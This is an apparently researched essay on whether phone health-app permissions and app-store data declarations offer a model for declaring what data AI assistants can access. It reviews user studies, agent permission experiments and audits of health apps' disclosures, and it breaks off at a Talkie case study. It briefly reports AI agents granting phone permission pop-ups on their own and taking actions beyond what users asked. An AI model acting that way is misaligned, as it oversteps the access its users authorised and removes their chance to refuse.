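# Health app permissions as a precedent for AI data-access declarations

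## How phone permissions and data declarations work

A permission is a right that a phone's operating system gives an app to access one kind of protected data, such as the user's contacts, or one device function, such as the microphone. Google's Android and Apple's iOS both use permissions. The two companies also run the main app stores for these phones, where they require developers to publish a list of the kinds of data each app collects. Health apps are the best-studied test of both permissions and these lists. AI assistants built on large language models now connect to much of the same data, and one proposal is that their makers should publish a similar list.

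Suppose a user links an AI assistant to their phone's step counter and their hospital's patient portal, as ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to do since July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). For the step counter, the phone shows a list of data types, and the user switches on steps and leaves the rest off. The hospital connection doesn't use the phone's permission system. The user picks the hospital from a list inside the assistant, signs in to the portal and accepts a consent screen. The records then travel over the internet to the assistant's company, sometimes through an intermediary. In an earlier OpenAI announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the intermediary was a company named b.well.

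The user has agreed that the assistant may read step counts, that the hospital may release records, and that the assistant's company may handle both as its privacy policy describes. It is much less clear that they have agreed to the assistant looking through their medical record while it helps them choose a restaurant. Yet *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, includes almost exactly that example, for someone with a food allergy.

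### The Android model

Android runs every app in a sandbox, which limits the phone resources the app can reach. Apps can use the camera, location, text messages and other sensitive resources only through the operating system. The developer must declare this access before release in the app's manifest, a file that lists every permission the app may use. If the app tries to use a protected function without this declaration, the attempt typically fails with a security error. According to Google's *App security*, Android makes these checks at the lowest possible level of the system so that apps cannot bypass them.

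Declaring a permission does not always give an app access. Android sorts most permissions by risk. "Normal" permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, carry little risk, and the system grants them at installation without a prompt. "Dangerous" permissions, such as reading the calendar, give access to private data or some control over the device. The app has to request these while it is running, and the user allows or denies access in a system dialog. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to request access as late as possible, so that a messaging app requests the microphone only when the user presses the button to send a voice message. It also advises them to check before each access that the app still holds the permission, because users can withdraw it in the phone's settings.

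Android bundles related permissions into groups to reduce the number of dialogs, and the user decides on the whole group. This means users can grant more access than a dialog describes. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dialog asking to let Snapchat "make and manage phone calls". Tapping "allow" also let the app read the phone's unique identification number. Only 6.1% of the people surveyed for the paper could work out from the system's descriptions what the groups covered.

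Android checks whether an app holds a permission but does not track the data afterwards. Shen and colleagues cite the March 2018 news that Facebook's Android app had uploaded users' call histories and text messages to the company's servers. Those users had granted the permissions, and some discovered the copying only when they downloaded their Facebook data.

The dialog at the moment of use is a fairly late addition. Until 2015, Android showed the whole list of dangerous permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or go without the app. Google had a serious argument for this install-time model, which *App security* still contains. People about to install an app are comparing it with alternatives and have not yet committed time or money to it, while frequent dialogs teach people to tap "OK" without reading. But users had to decide about the microphone before they had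 seen any feature that needed it, and they could not refuse it alone.

Android 6.0 moved dangerous permissions to the runtime model, in which apps request access while they are running. iOS had used this model since 2012. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues gave two reasons to expect better decisions from it. The request often appears when the user reaches the feature that needs the data, which makes the purpose easier to see, and developers can add their own explanation. In Android 10, according to Google's *Runtime permissions*, a user can allow access always, only while the app is in use, or not at all. For text messages and call logs, the user's consent is no longer enough. The app must also be on an approved list, and the store that installs the app can keep it off that list.

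The change took years to reach the apps people already had. For compatibility, Android 6 to 9 kept granting apps written for older versions every permission they requested at installation. Shen and colleagues collected the permission settings of 4,636 Android users in mid-2018 and found that 61.8% still had at least one such app. A new disclosure rule for software already in use would probably also take years to reach older programs.

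### How the phone divides health data

Health data has its own, finer system. On Android it centres on Health Connect, a shared store on the phone where fitness and health apps write data that other apps can read. Google's *Health Connect data types* sorts this data into seven broad categories: activity, body measurement, cycle tracking, nutrition, sleep, vitals and wellness. Users grant access more narrowly, because nearly every data type has separate read and write permissions, all of which Google classes as "dangerous". An app that reads heart rate, blood pressure and sleep needs three read permissions, plus another to read in the background and one more to read data older than 30 days.

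Permissions can be divided very finely. Google's *HealthPermissions*, the reference list for developers, has a separate read permission for each of nearly sixty symptoms, from acne to wheezing, and no single permission that covers them all. Medical records have twelve read permissions, including ones for conditions, medications, laboratory results, pregnancy, social history and visits, but only one write permission. (The medical-records part is still experimental, and Google has yet to finish the store policy for it.) The list also mistakenly describes the permission to read alcohol data as a permission to *write* it. This error is harmless because Android enforces the permission and not its description, whereas a data declaration consists entirely of descriptions.

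Google adds a human review for health permissions. Its *Android Health Permissions* requires developers to justify each permission to the Play Store, and "Needed for app functionality" is not a sufficient reason. Reproductive health, alcohol use, clinical vital signs and symptoms get closer scrutiny. Developers may not use health data for advertising, credit decisions or insurance eligibility. Google describes six main approved uses, such as fitness coaching, medical care and research. A general-purpose AI assistant is not one of them, although an assistant's health features might qualify as coaching or care. Google also wants AI agents to check which data sources exist on the phone before they ask for access, instead of requesting everything.

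Apple's equivalent is HealthKit, the software behind the Health app on iPhones. It too separates reading from writing and handles permission for each data type separately, so a user can share a step count and withhold blood glucose, an example from Apple's *Protecting user privacy*. Two features have no obvious counterpart in ordinary app permissions. First, an app is not told when the user has refused. It gets an empty result, as if no such data existed, because the mere fact that someone tracks a certain type of data can reveal a health condition, as Apple explains in *Protecting access to user's health data*. Second, permission to read a data type covers data from every source, which users probably do not expect. An app with access to heart rate gets the readings from the watch, the gym machine and any other app that has written them.

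The same permission system covers hospital records on the iPhone. The user signs in to the hospital from the Health app, and the phone downloads the records directly. Any other app must then request permission to read each type of record separately. Apple's *HKClinicalTypeIdentifier* lists nine types, including free-text clinical notes and insurance coverage. Requests for these types appear on a separate permission screen with a link to the app's privacy policy. Apple's *Health Records Directory Listing FAQ* explains that, by default, an app must also ask again before it reads records that arrive later.

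A laboratory result can therefore reach an app in two ways. If it comes through the phone, the user has a switch for laboratory results. If the app gets it through a direct sign-in to the portal, as in the opening case, the user has only the choices offered on the sign-in screens, which the hospital or its software supplier typically controls.

### Permission, form and policy

People often use "privacy permissions" to mean three separate things. The operating system enforces permissions. The developer fills in the store data form, which lists the data collected and shared and appears on the app's store page. Google's version is the Data safety section and Apple's is the privacy label. Lawyers usually write the privacy policy, a legal text about everything the company does with personal data. Apple and Google both require a privacy policy from any app that reads their health data stores. Google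 expects it to cover what data the app collects and accesses, how the company uses, stores, shares and secures that data, and when it deletes it.

An app's permissions and its Data safety form can differ even when the developer has been truthful, because they cover different things. Google shows both to people browsing its store, and tells them that the permissions list is based on technical information about the app, while the Data safety section is based on what the developer declares. The form defines "collecting" data as sending it off the device, so an app could read a user's blood glucose every five minutes, process it on the phone and truthfully declare that it collects nothing. Developers include on the form any data that their server holds only in memory for the duration of one request, but that data does not appear on the public page.

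The term "sharing" excludes transfers to a service provider that processes data on the developer's instructions, transfers that the user initiates and would expect, and transfers the user has agreed to after a prominent notice. A developer who sends lab results to an outside AI company for analysis could therefore often leave that company off the list of recipients.

The form is also much less detailed than the permissions. It has two health entries, "health info" and "fitness info". An app that reads only cough records and an app that reads pregnancy records, conditions and medications would show the same words on their store pages.

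Nobody checks these declarations the way Android checks a permission. Google tells developers that its review "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of what they enter, though it may act on discrepancies it notices. Apple's labels are also self-reported. Audits have found many of the declarations wrong. Apple's App Privacy Report comes closer to evidence, since users can turn it on to see how often apps actually access their data (Apple, 2025).

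### What changes when the app is an AI system

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out steps itself by calling tools, which are functions or outside services that let it read data or act. In practice, assistants and agents overlap. ChatGPT, for example, answers questions but can also look up a laboratory result or send a message through another service. A connected source is an account or data store, such as Apple Health or a hospital portal, that the user has linked to the assistant. Memory is what the system keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones.

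Suppose the user from the opening case asks the assistant why they have been so tired. The system can *reach* everything the user has linked, including every step count and whatever records the hospital released, perhaps ten years of them. To answer, the model might *read* a small part, such as the last blood test and the medication list. It may *keep* some of this in the conversation history or as a memory, and it may *share* some of it, for instance in a message to a doctor. It may also *infer* things that no source contains. Google's permission for hospital visits covers the name of the organisation as well as the time and place. If a user withholds their diagnoses but shares their visits, any competent reader could infer kidney failure from weekly appointments at a dialysis clinic.

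Phone controls fit these stages unevenly. Permissions limit what an app can reach, and Apple's report shows some of what apps read. The store forms cover data that leaves the phone, and so part of what developers keep and share. Inference gets very little attention. Google's form requires developers to list a location they have inferred from an internet address, and Google's health guidance extends to apps that use ordinary permissions, such as the camera or location, to "infer" health information. Apple's empty results guard against one inference.

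A data-access declaration, an idea borrowed from phones, is a published statement of the data categories an AI system can reach in use, with the purposes and the recipients. Proponents tend to say that the system should declare what it "accesses", which could mean either the data it can reach or the data it actually reads. The difference matters little for a conventional app, because the developer wrote the code that reads the data and can say in advance when it runs. An agent's developer can't, because the model picks its tools in response to each request. The developer can declare beforehand what the agent can reach, but the declaration may be so broad that users learn little from it. An exact account of what the agent read is possible only afterwards, from a log.

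Disclosing training data is different from declaring what data an AI product can access during use. A company collects training data before it releases a model, and that data is the same for every user. Access during use concerns one person's own records. It changes whenever that person links a new source, and the person can still refuse it. The two overlap when a company trains on conversations. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the records that users sync, but a user's settings determine whether it can use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models.

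## What people do when asked for permission

A data notice protects people only if they pay attention to it, understand it, care about it and then refuse something. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested Android's older install-time permission lists against these steps and found that most participants either did not notice the lists or did not understand them. Later researchers have studied runtime prompts and, more recently, the prompts that AI agents show.

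### The list before installation

Felt and colleagues ran two studies in autumn 2011 so that each could check the other. One was an online survey of 308 Android users in the United States and Canada. In the other, the researchers watched 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area use their own phones in a coffee shop. They told participants they wanted to know how people choose and use apps, and did not mention security until late in the session. They asked each person to find and install a coupon app while thinking aloud.

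In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked at them. Another ten didn't look but knew the permissions list existed. The remaining ten didn't know about it, although they had all just gone through the screen that displayed it. Two of them had mistaken the screen for legal terms, which they never read.

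The survey also tested understanding. Each respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from eleven, about what a permission warning would let an app do. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three right. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. In the more lenient coffee-shop test, participants explained in their own words the permissions of an app they already used. They averaged 39%, and six of the 25 (24%) scored 70% or more.

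Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (27) as knew that it allowed calls (30). The researchers then asked the coffee-shop group whether their chosen app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly believed that it could, and several of them pointed to another permission that sounded similar. To know that it couldn't, they would have had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts, one of 134 at the time. Someone reading a data-access declaration would have the same problem, because it is hard to tell what "health info" leaves out without knowing the other categories.

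In the survey, 56.7% of respondents said they had abandoned an installation because of permissions. In person, when the interviewer asked which app and why, only five of 25 people (20%) could give details. The survey figure is probably inflated, since respondents had just taken a quiz about permissions and the "yes" options came first. Two of the five had done very badly on the comprehension test, and one of those two could not explain any permission correctly. Only two of the 25 understood permissions reasonably well, paid attention to them and had acted on them.

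With only 24 people, an observed 17% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 5% to 37%. The attention result is more credible than that range suggests, because the survey found almost the same figure using different people and a different method. The 20% and 24% figures don't have that support.

Felt and colleagues advised against letting users refuse permissions one at a time before they understood permissions better, because the choice would add complexity without adding control. Google introduced this choice anyway in 2015.

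### Prompts while an app is running

Bonné and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, followed 157 Android users in the United States for six weeks on their own phones. A research app detected when someone had allowed or denied a permission and then asked them why. Participants allowed 84% of 2,676 requests, though 49% of them refused at least once. They refused 23% of microphone requests, the highest rate for any permission, and 10% of calendar requests.

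Their reasons were mostly about what the app was for. When people granted a permission, they did so in 68% of cases because they wanted a feature that needed it, in 32% because they trusted the developer, and in 10% because they wanted the screen to go away. When they refused, the most common reason was that they thought the app shouldn't need the data. This is some evidence that asking at the moment of use helps, since people were comparing the request with what they were trying to do, but it doesn't show that they knew what data they were sharing.

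Right after allowing a permission, people said in 10% of cases that they minded. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked hypothetical questions about access that apps on the same phones already had, such as how comfortable the person would be if a certain app could see the photos on their device. In 29% of these cases, the answer was "not at all comfortable". The two figures cover different sets of apps, so they do not measure regret over time. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording, because "storage" sounds more harmless than "your photos". The participants may also have been more relaxed about privacy than most people, since they had all agreed to install an app that monitored their phone.

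The most relevant study for health data is by Shen and colleagues, who showed 68 iPhone users a request for access to step counts only. Nearly half (48.5%) thought it would also let the app read their heart rate, and 45.6% thought it covered their workout history. Apple's separate permissions are little help to users who assume that every health request covers everything. Felt and colleagues had found the same effect with Android's broad headings, and argued that people who think every app gets dangerous access have little reason to read the details.

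Users were also unsure which rules applied to which app. When asked about one of the older apps that still got every permission at installation, 38.3% of the 180 Android users surveyed wrongly expected it to ask again later. Only one of the people whose phone settings showed such an app had withdrawn a permission from it. Of the 20 people the researchers interviewed, two reviewed their permissions regularly and eight never did. Yet when the researchers had them look, five quickly found access they hadn't expected. One was surprised that WhatsApp had their location.

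Of the iPhone users surveyed, 54.7% did not know that the developer writes the explanation inside the permission dialog, and most of these thought it came from the system. People could give a developer's own data declaration the same unearned trust if it appeared on an official-looking page. Developers also have reasons to word permission explanations in their own favour. *SCOPE* (2026) examines the explanations in 600 apps for "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they did not intend.

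Some of the evidence from Shen and colleagues is more encouraging. By the time of their survey, Apple's location dialog let people allow access only while the app was in use, and about 83% of iPhone users understood that "always allow" included background access. They cite a 2013 study, from before the change, in which only 17% knew what background apps could do. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is large. People who understood a permission also tended to grant it less often. When a fictional ride-sharing app asked for calendar access, 56.2% of the iPhone users who understood the permission allowed it, compared with 66.4% of those who didn't. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant in three of six such comparisons.

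Newer research has found much the same. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about 14 popular Android apps, some with a short scenario and screenshots. Users tended to grant too much. The researchers also had a language model make the same decisions from each person's written privacy preferences. Where the two disagreed, people who reconsidered preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. This suggests that many permission decisions are not firmly held, but participants saw the model's reasons along with its choice, which may have persuaded some of them.

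People appear to pay even less attention to app stores' data forms. In *PrivacyAssist* (2026), which tested a warning tool, 19.2% of participants said they regularly checked app permissions and 9.6% said they consistently read Google's Data safety section. Only 13.5% considered the section clear. These are self-reports, so the true figures are probably lower.

Online surveys also tend to miss people who read with difficulty. For *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), researchers interviewed people with limited literacy in Urdu about Android's permission prompts. After the interviews, the researchers explained that "Allow" gives lasting access and corrected mistaken beliefs, such as that deleting a photo from the phone's gallery also removes it from a company's server.

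### What people let an AI assistant share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked similar questions about assistants. They recruited 205 people in the United States and kept the answers of 203. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and decided, for each of 20 requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details, whether it could share specific data with a tool. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. In a quarter of the requests, the researchers added data that the task did not need.

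The permanent answers varied a good deal by subject:

| Setting | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

Health ranks surprisingly near the top, well above shopping. This may be partly because the category mixes fitness goals with medical matters, but participants also gave permanent access to a hospital booking tool in 54.0% of cases and to a pregnancy app in 41.0%. Test and diagnostic results were among the ten data types on which people disagreed least, alongside music history and hobbies. Even participants who had named health as a privacy concern chose "always share" 44.6% of the time.

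People both over-granted, sharing data the task didn't need, and under-granted, withholding data it did. No participant avoided both errors for every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data. Over-granting was much more common, and only 3.0% of participants never did it. People shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time even when they correctly judged that it didn't. Under-granting was concentrated in data that people recognise as sensitive. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, even though some tasks could not work without them.

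Some people evidently notice when an assistant asks for more data than it needs. Among requests that included unnecessary data, the share of participants who never answered "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%.

Participants responded to vignettes, or short imagined scenarios, so the results cannot show what they would do with their own records. Nobody shared real data or got the flight or the appointment. The researchers asked about privacy attitudes first, to make participants more careful, and attached a warning to every decision, which an ordinary product might not do. On the other hand, sharing an imaginary diagnosis carries no risk. I would guess the differences between subjects are more reliable than the percentages.

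Wu and colleagues ran the study partly to build software that could answer such requests for the user. Their predictor combines a language model, which uses the person's earlier choices and some facts about them, with a system similar to those that recommend films, which fills gaps using the choices of people who made similar ones. It matched the participants' choices 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor answered only if it was confident, but it then covered just 25.9% of requests and would leave the rest to the user.

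With no earlier choices to learn from, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. Approving every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, since people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data. The predictor had still learned something, because people had allowed 83% of the requests it approved, but it also refused many that they had allowed. With one to four earlier queries to learn from, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

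The test was also easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on permanent answers, from 181 people, and left out all "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of the total. They also write that, after counting over-granting, they analysed only requests for data that the task needed. If they tested the predictor only on those requests, its accuracy is no evidence that it would stop an assistant from taking more data than it needs.

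### Prompt fatigue

Software that learns from past approvals also depends on people having thought about what they approved. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful with AI agents over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their past approvals would therefore partly reflect tiredness.

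Felt and colleagues had already seen signs of this with a prompt that appeared only once per app. Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had stopped worrying about location because so many of her apps asked for it.

AI agents can ask for permission far more often than health apps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that rate proves little by itself. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the vendor running the study replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

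Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a shell command differs from a request to read a blood test. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from fatigue. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may be easier to judge because people can compare them with what they asked for, although some of those rejections are presumably just requests for changes.

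Some users stop reviewing permission requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

One remedy is to let people set rules in advance, by category, in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask"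 or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

The rule-setters did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower. Because the three designs differed in several ways, Yan cannot say which feature caused the difference. The actions were scripted, so nobody's real messages or money were at risk. The result is worrying for data-access declarations because these people had clear categories and a real power to refuse, and mostly postponed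 the decision.

When an AI agent operates a phone, it can answer permission pop-ups itself, without involving the person. In tests reported in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), four models granted between 20.9% and 63.6% of the higher-risk requests.

### Can a careful minority protect everyone else?

One reading of this research is that disclosure to users doesn't work. The evidence is strong for the typical user and comes from several methods over more than a decade. Most people don't read the permission list, many who do misread it, and people approve most requests they see.

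Felt and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from their own results. Five of their 25 coffee-shop participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. If people like these wrote bad reviews of intrusive apps, everyone else could benefit without reading permissions. Reviews did reach users, as 71% of the survey respondents had looked at them before their last installation, and six of the 25 people interviewed had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

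There is less evidence that reviews tell people much about privacy. Shen and colleagues looked at the 1,000 most helpful reviews of a popular free game and found that 14 concerned permissions. The attentive participants in the 2012 study had no formal technical training, and Android then gave them no way to see how an app used its access, so they could complain that a torch app wanted their contacts but could not check whether it had copied them.

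Warnings seem to influence people's decisions more than reassurance. Shen and colleagues showed people positive or negative messages about an app, and the negative ones changed more decisions. One participant in a study by Bonné and colleagues removed an app after reading that it was sending information to China. In the *PrivacyAssist* tests, 73.1% said they would cancel an installation after a clear warning, though they may not do so in practice. The people surveyed by Shen and colleagues rated the share of other users who had granted a permission as the least helpful information. That seems sensible, since people grant many permissions with little thought.

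It is plausible that a careful minority protects other users, and there is some evidence for it, but none of these researchers measured whether it had happened. The mechanism would also work differently for AI assistants. One person's warning about a phone app applies to others because they all install the same code. Users of the same assistant may link different accounts and ask different questions, so what it reads for one person is a poor guide to what it will read for another. The list of data categories it can reach varies much less between users, so journalists, researchers and a few patient users could examine that list on behalf of the rest, provided that it is accurate.

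## What health apps collect compared with what they disclose

A careful minority of users can protect the rest only if the published information is accurate. Researchers have checked its accuracy by comparing what health apps do with what their developers disclose, mostly in privacy policies. They can study an app's behavior by reading its code or capturing its network traffic, and the two methods can produce very different results for the same apps.

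### Reading code and capturing traffic

In static analysis, researchers unpack an app's installation file and read its code without running the app. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests. Researchers search the code for Android functions that fetch personal data, such as the phone number, and for known trackers, which are third-party code that reports on an app's users to another company. Software can do this for thousands of apps. The result shows what an app could do, which is usually more than it does, because some code never runs. For example, a developer who adds an outside library for one feature gets its other functions too. Static analysis can also miss a tracker if its code is disguised.

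In dynamic analysis, researchers run the app on a phone and record its internet traffic. This shows only what the app did during the test, so a tester who never opens the diary page won't see the app upload the diary. Many apps also refuse to connect through the researchers' equipment, a defence called certificate pinning. Unless the researchers can disable it, they learn which server the app contacted but not what it sent. They also see only the first transfer, so they can't tell from the phone whether the developer's server forwards a diary entry to an AI company.

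Reading an app's code tends to overstate what the app does, while capturing its traffic tends to understate it. Traffic capture can occasionally overstate too, when the phone's own activity is attributed to an app. *Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out traffic from Google's own system services removed 74.6% of the false matches in its test data.

### From 79 certified apps to 20,000

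England's National Health Service (NHS) ran a library of health apps that it had certified as clinically safe and compliant with data protection law. For privacy, the certification relied largely on developers to declare what data their apps transmitted. In an early study, *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015) tested 79 of these apps over six months. They tried every button and menu, then used the apps as a patient might, entering invented but plausible information.

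Of the 79 apps studied, 70 communicated with online services. Half of those, 35 apps, sent information that clearly identified the user, such as an email address, and 23 of the 35 sent it without encryption. No app sent anything that its privacy policy had ruled out. But among the 49 apps that sent data and had a policy, 38 sent at least one kind of data that the policy didn't mention. Much of this would not have surprised users, because they had typed in the information themselves, but 12 of the 49 apps sent usage statistics without disclosing it. The main failing was that policies left things out, and an official certification process based on developers' declarations had not detected this.

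In the largest study, *Analysing Privacy Issues of Android Mobile Health and Medical Applications* (2020), Tangari, Ikram and colleagues identified 20,991 health apps in Google's store in late 2019 and tested the 15,893 free ones. They found that 88% of the apps could collect personal data, but saw only 4% transmit any. The BMJ published the work in 2021.

The 88% figure comes from reading the apps' code. The abstract of the submitted manuscript stated that these apps "collect/share" user data, which is more than code can show. The BMJ's *Patients should be informed about potential privacy risks before installation and use*, a summary of the published article, more carefully says they "could access and potentially share" it. Most of the data was not medical. About two thirds of apps could collect advertising identifiers or cookies, and a third could collect the user's email address.

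The 4% figure (616 apps) comes from traffic capture, in which an automated program performed about 35 actions in each app, such as opening a menu or pressing a button, in a three-minute session. In *Health apps are designed to track and share*, an editorial published with the article, Grundy, Jibb and colleagues pointed out that smaller studies had found far more sharing when they explored apps fully. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, cited two studies from 2019. In one, 92% of apps for depression and smoking cessation sent data to a third party, and in the other, 79% of top-rated Android health apps shared user data.

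According to Myers and colleagues, the three-minute test also could not detect personal data in encoded form or in the traffic of apps with certificate pinning. It counted only certain kinds of information, such as names, postcodes and device identifiers. In the same test, 9% of apps contacted a known tracker, more than twice the 4%.

The 4% is therefore a minimum, the 88% is closer to a maximum, and the in-depth studies are probably the best guide to the apps people actually use. More than a third of the apps in the large study had fewer than 1,000 installations. (The 88% might also have been different for a cleaner sample. When Myers and colleagues labelled apps from the same two store categories by hand, they judged only 71.5% of them to be health apps.)

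Tangari and colleagues also compared the apps with their privacy policies. About 28% of the 20,991 apps had no working policy. This was much more common among obscure apps: 42% of those with fewer than 100 installations had none, against 6% of those with a million or more. The researchers then took the 3,148 transmissions of personal data they had captured and checked each one against the app's policy:

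| Result | Share of transmissions |
|---|---|
| The policy disclosed this kind of data | 47.2% |
| The policy did not disclose it | 24.1% |
| The app had no policy | 28.7% |

Tangari and colleagues call the 24.1% "violating", but they tested whether the policy disclosed the data, so the category includes cases where the policy didn't mention it, as with the NHS apps. They used a machine-learning model to analyze the policies, and some of the violations are presumably its mistakes. The BMJ's summary gives 15,480 violating transmissions, which must be an error, since the researchers captured only 3,148 in total.

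The researchers checked ten of the most popular apps by hand. Four fully matched their policies and three had no policy. The other three sent data that their policies did not disclose. One of these, a period tracker with more than 100 million downloads, sent the user's postcode.

Health apps still did better than other apps, with about 6% containing six or more third-party libraries, compared with 43% of the non-health apps. The non-health apps were all popular ones, though, so popularity may explain some of the difference.

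### Permissions without a clear use

Myers and colleagues looked for health apps that request more access than they need. They collected 10,688 free Android health apps in spring 2024 and trained a language model to predict, from an app's store description, which permissions the app should need. They then compared the predictions with the permissions requested in the apps' manifests. Of the 10,036 apps they could compare, 69% requested at least one permission that the description did not justify.

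One example is a fitness app with 163 million downloads. Its developer describes it as a step counter and activity monitor, but it requests access to contacts and call logs. These requests look excessive, but an app may need a permission that its developer hasn't explained. Some fitness apps show calls and messages on the user's watch, and a developer might not mention that in the description. The 69% figure is better evidence of poor explanations than of spying.

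Huckvale and colleagues examined the apps' traffic as well as their permissions. Of the 42 Android apps they tested, 16 requested location, but only five of those had a clear reason to. However, they found no sign that any app had collected data through a permission it had no visible use for, and they concluded that the permission lists were inaccurate rather than malicious.

*Your Doctor is Spying on You* (Stevenson and Das, 2025), a study of 272 Android health apps, reports that 26.1% of the apps request precise location "without disclosure" and that 73 send text messages without notice. These results come from a tool that compares the permissions in an app's manifest with the functions in its code, and flags functions that would need a permission the manifest doesn't list. But Android normally blocks undeclared access, so the flagged functions are more likely to be unused code, much of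 it from outside libraries, than code that sent texts from users' phones.

The location percentage, 26.1%, is also wrong because it divides the 71 apps the tool flagged by all 272, though the tool had processed only 150. Among those 150, the share was 47%. Stevenson and Das captured no traffic, so their study cannot show what the apps sent. Their simpler counts are more reliable. For example, 176 of the 272 apps requested the camera, and 42 allowed unencrypted connections.

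### Mental health apps in 2026

*What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence, though from a much smaller sample. It studied 25 Android apps for therapy, coaching, meditation and mood tracking, each with at least 10,000 downloads. Ten were mainly AI companions or chatbots. Nine of the 20 apps that the researchers could fully use asked mental health screening questions before the user had created an account.

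The researchers combined both methods. They checked the code of all 25 apps for 432 known trackers. They then used 20 of the apps by hand on a real phone, signing in, starting conversations and filling in mood check-ins. The other five required an access code from an employer, clinic or similar organisation. In the apps with a chatbot, they typed a distinctive made-up phrase to see where it went. They decrypted the traffic of eight apps and could see only the destinations for the other 12.

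Two of the researchers read every privacy policy, and two language models then did the same. The models' labels differed from the final human labels in 7 of 240 cases, too few to affect the main results.

All 25 apps contained at least one tracker, and 24 had at least one that their policy did not name. The researchers found 127 trackers, counting each one once for every app that contained it. The policies named 19 of them (15%), and thirteen apps named none. The researchers used 20 of the apps, which contained 111 trackers, and 77 of those trackers contacted their companies during the tests.

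Of those 77 trackers, 32 sold advertising or measured which adverts bring in users, and 14 of the 20 apps contacted at least one of these. The rest did things like collecting usage statistics, reporting crashes or sending notifications. Developers might reasonably see a crash reporter as part of running the app, but it still means another company receives information from a therapy app. The 15% figure is strict, because a policy that mentioned "analytics services" without naming them got no credit. It measures how often users could find out who received data about them, not how many apps broke the law.

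Four apps (Wysa, Youper, Happify and Aura) told new users that their information was private or confidential. Aura and Happify each contained 11 trackers, of which Aura named one and Happify named two.

The policies were more complete about the camera and microphone. Of the 21 apps that requested at least one of these permissions, 11 had policies that omitted at least one. In total, the policies disclosed 20 of the 33 permissions requested, or 61%. Georgiou and colleagues counted a permission if it was in the manifest, whether or not the app ever used it, since the user might be asked to grant it. So the 11 apps were not necessarily recording anyone. Four of them had an evident use for the camera or microphone, such as voice journaling in Rosebud, while the other seven had no clear use for the permission they left out.

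The policies also disclosed little about AI companies. Fourteen of the 25 mentioned that third-party AI services process user data, but only five named a provider, and the other nine used phrases like "AI services". Three more apps, including Talkie, had an AI chatbot as their main feature, but their policies did not mention third-party AI. These policies may not have omitted anything, since a company can run its own models.

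Even when a policy names the companies that receive data, the list may be incomplete. Rosebud's policy lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, but the researchers saw the app download a list of the models it uses that included one from Google. The coaching app Rocky sent the text of each coaching message straight from the phone to an Amazon text-to-speech service, but its policy did not mention Amazon. The researchers could find these two cases only because the information passed through the phone. For most apps, they could not check which AI company received a conversation.

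### One app from start to finish

Talkie, an AI companion app with more than 10 million downloads, lets people chat with AI characters, many of them written by other users. It is free with adverts. Georgiou and colleagues found the following:

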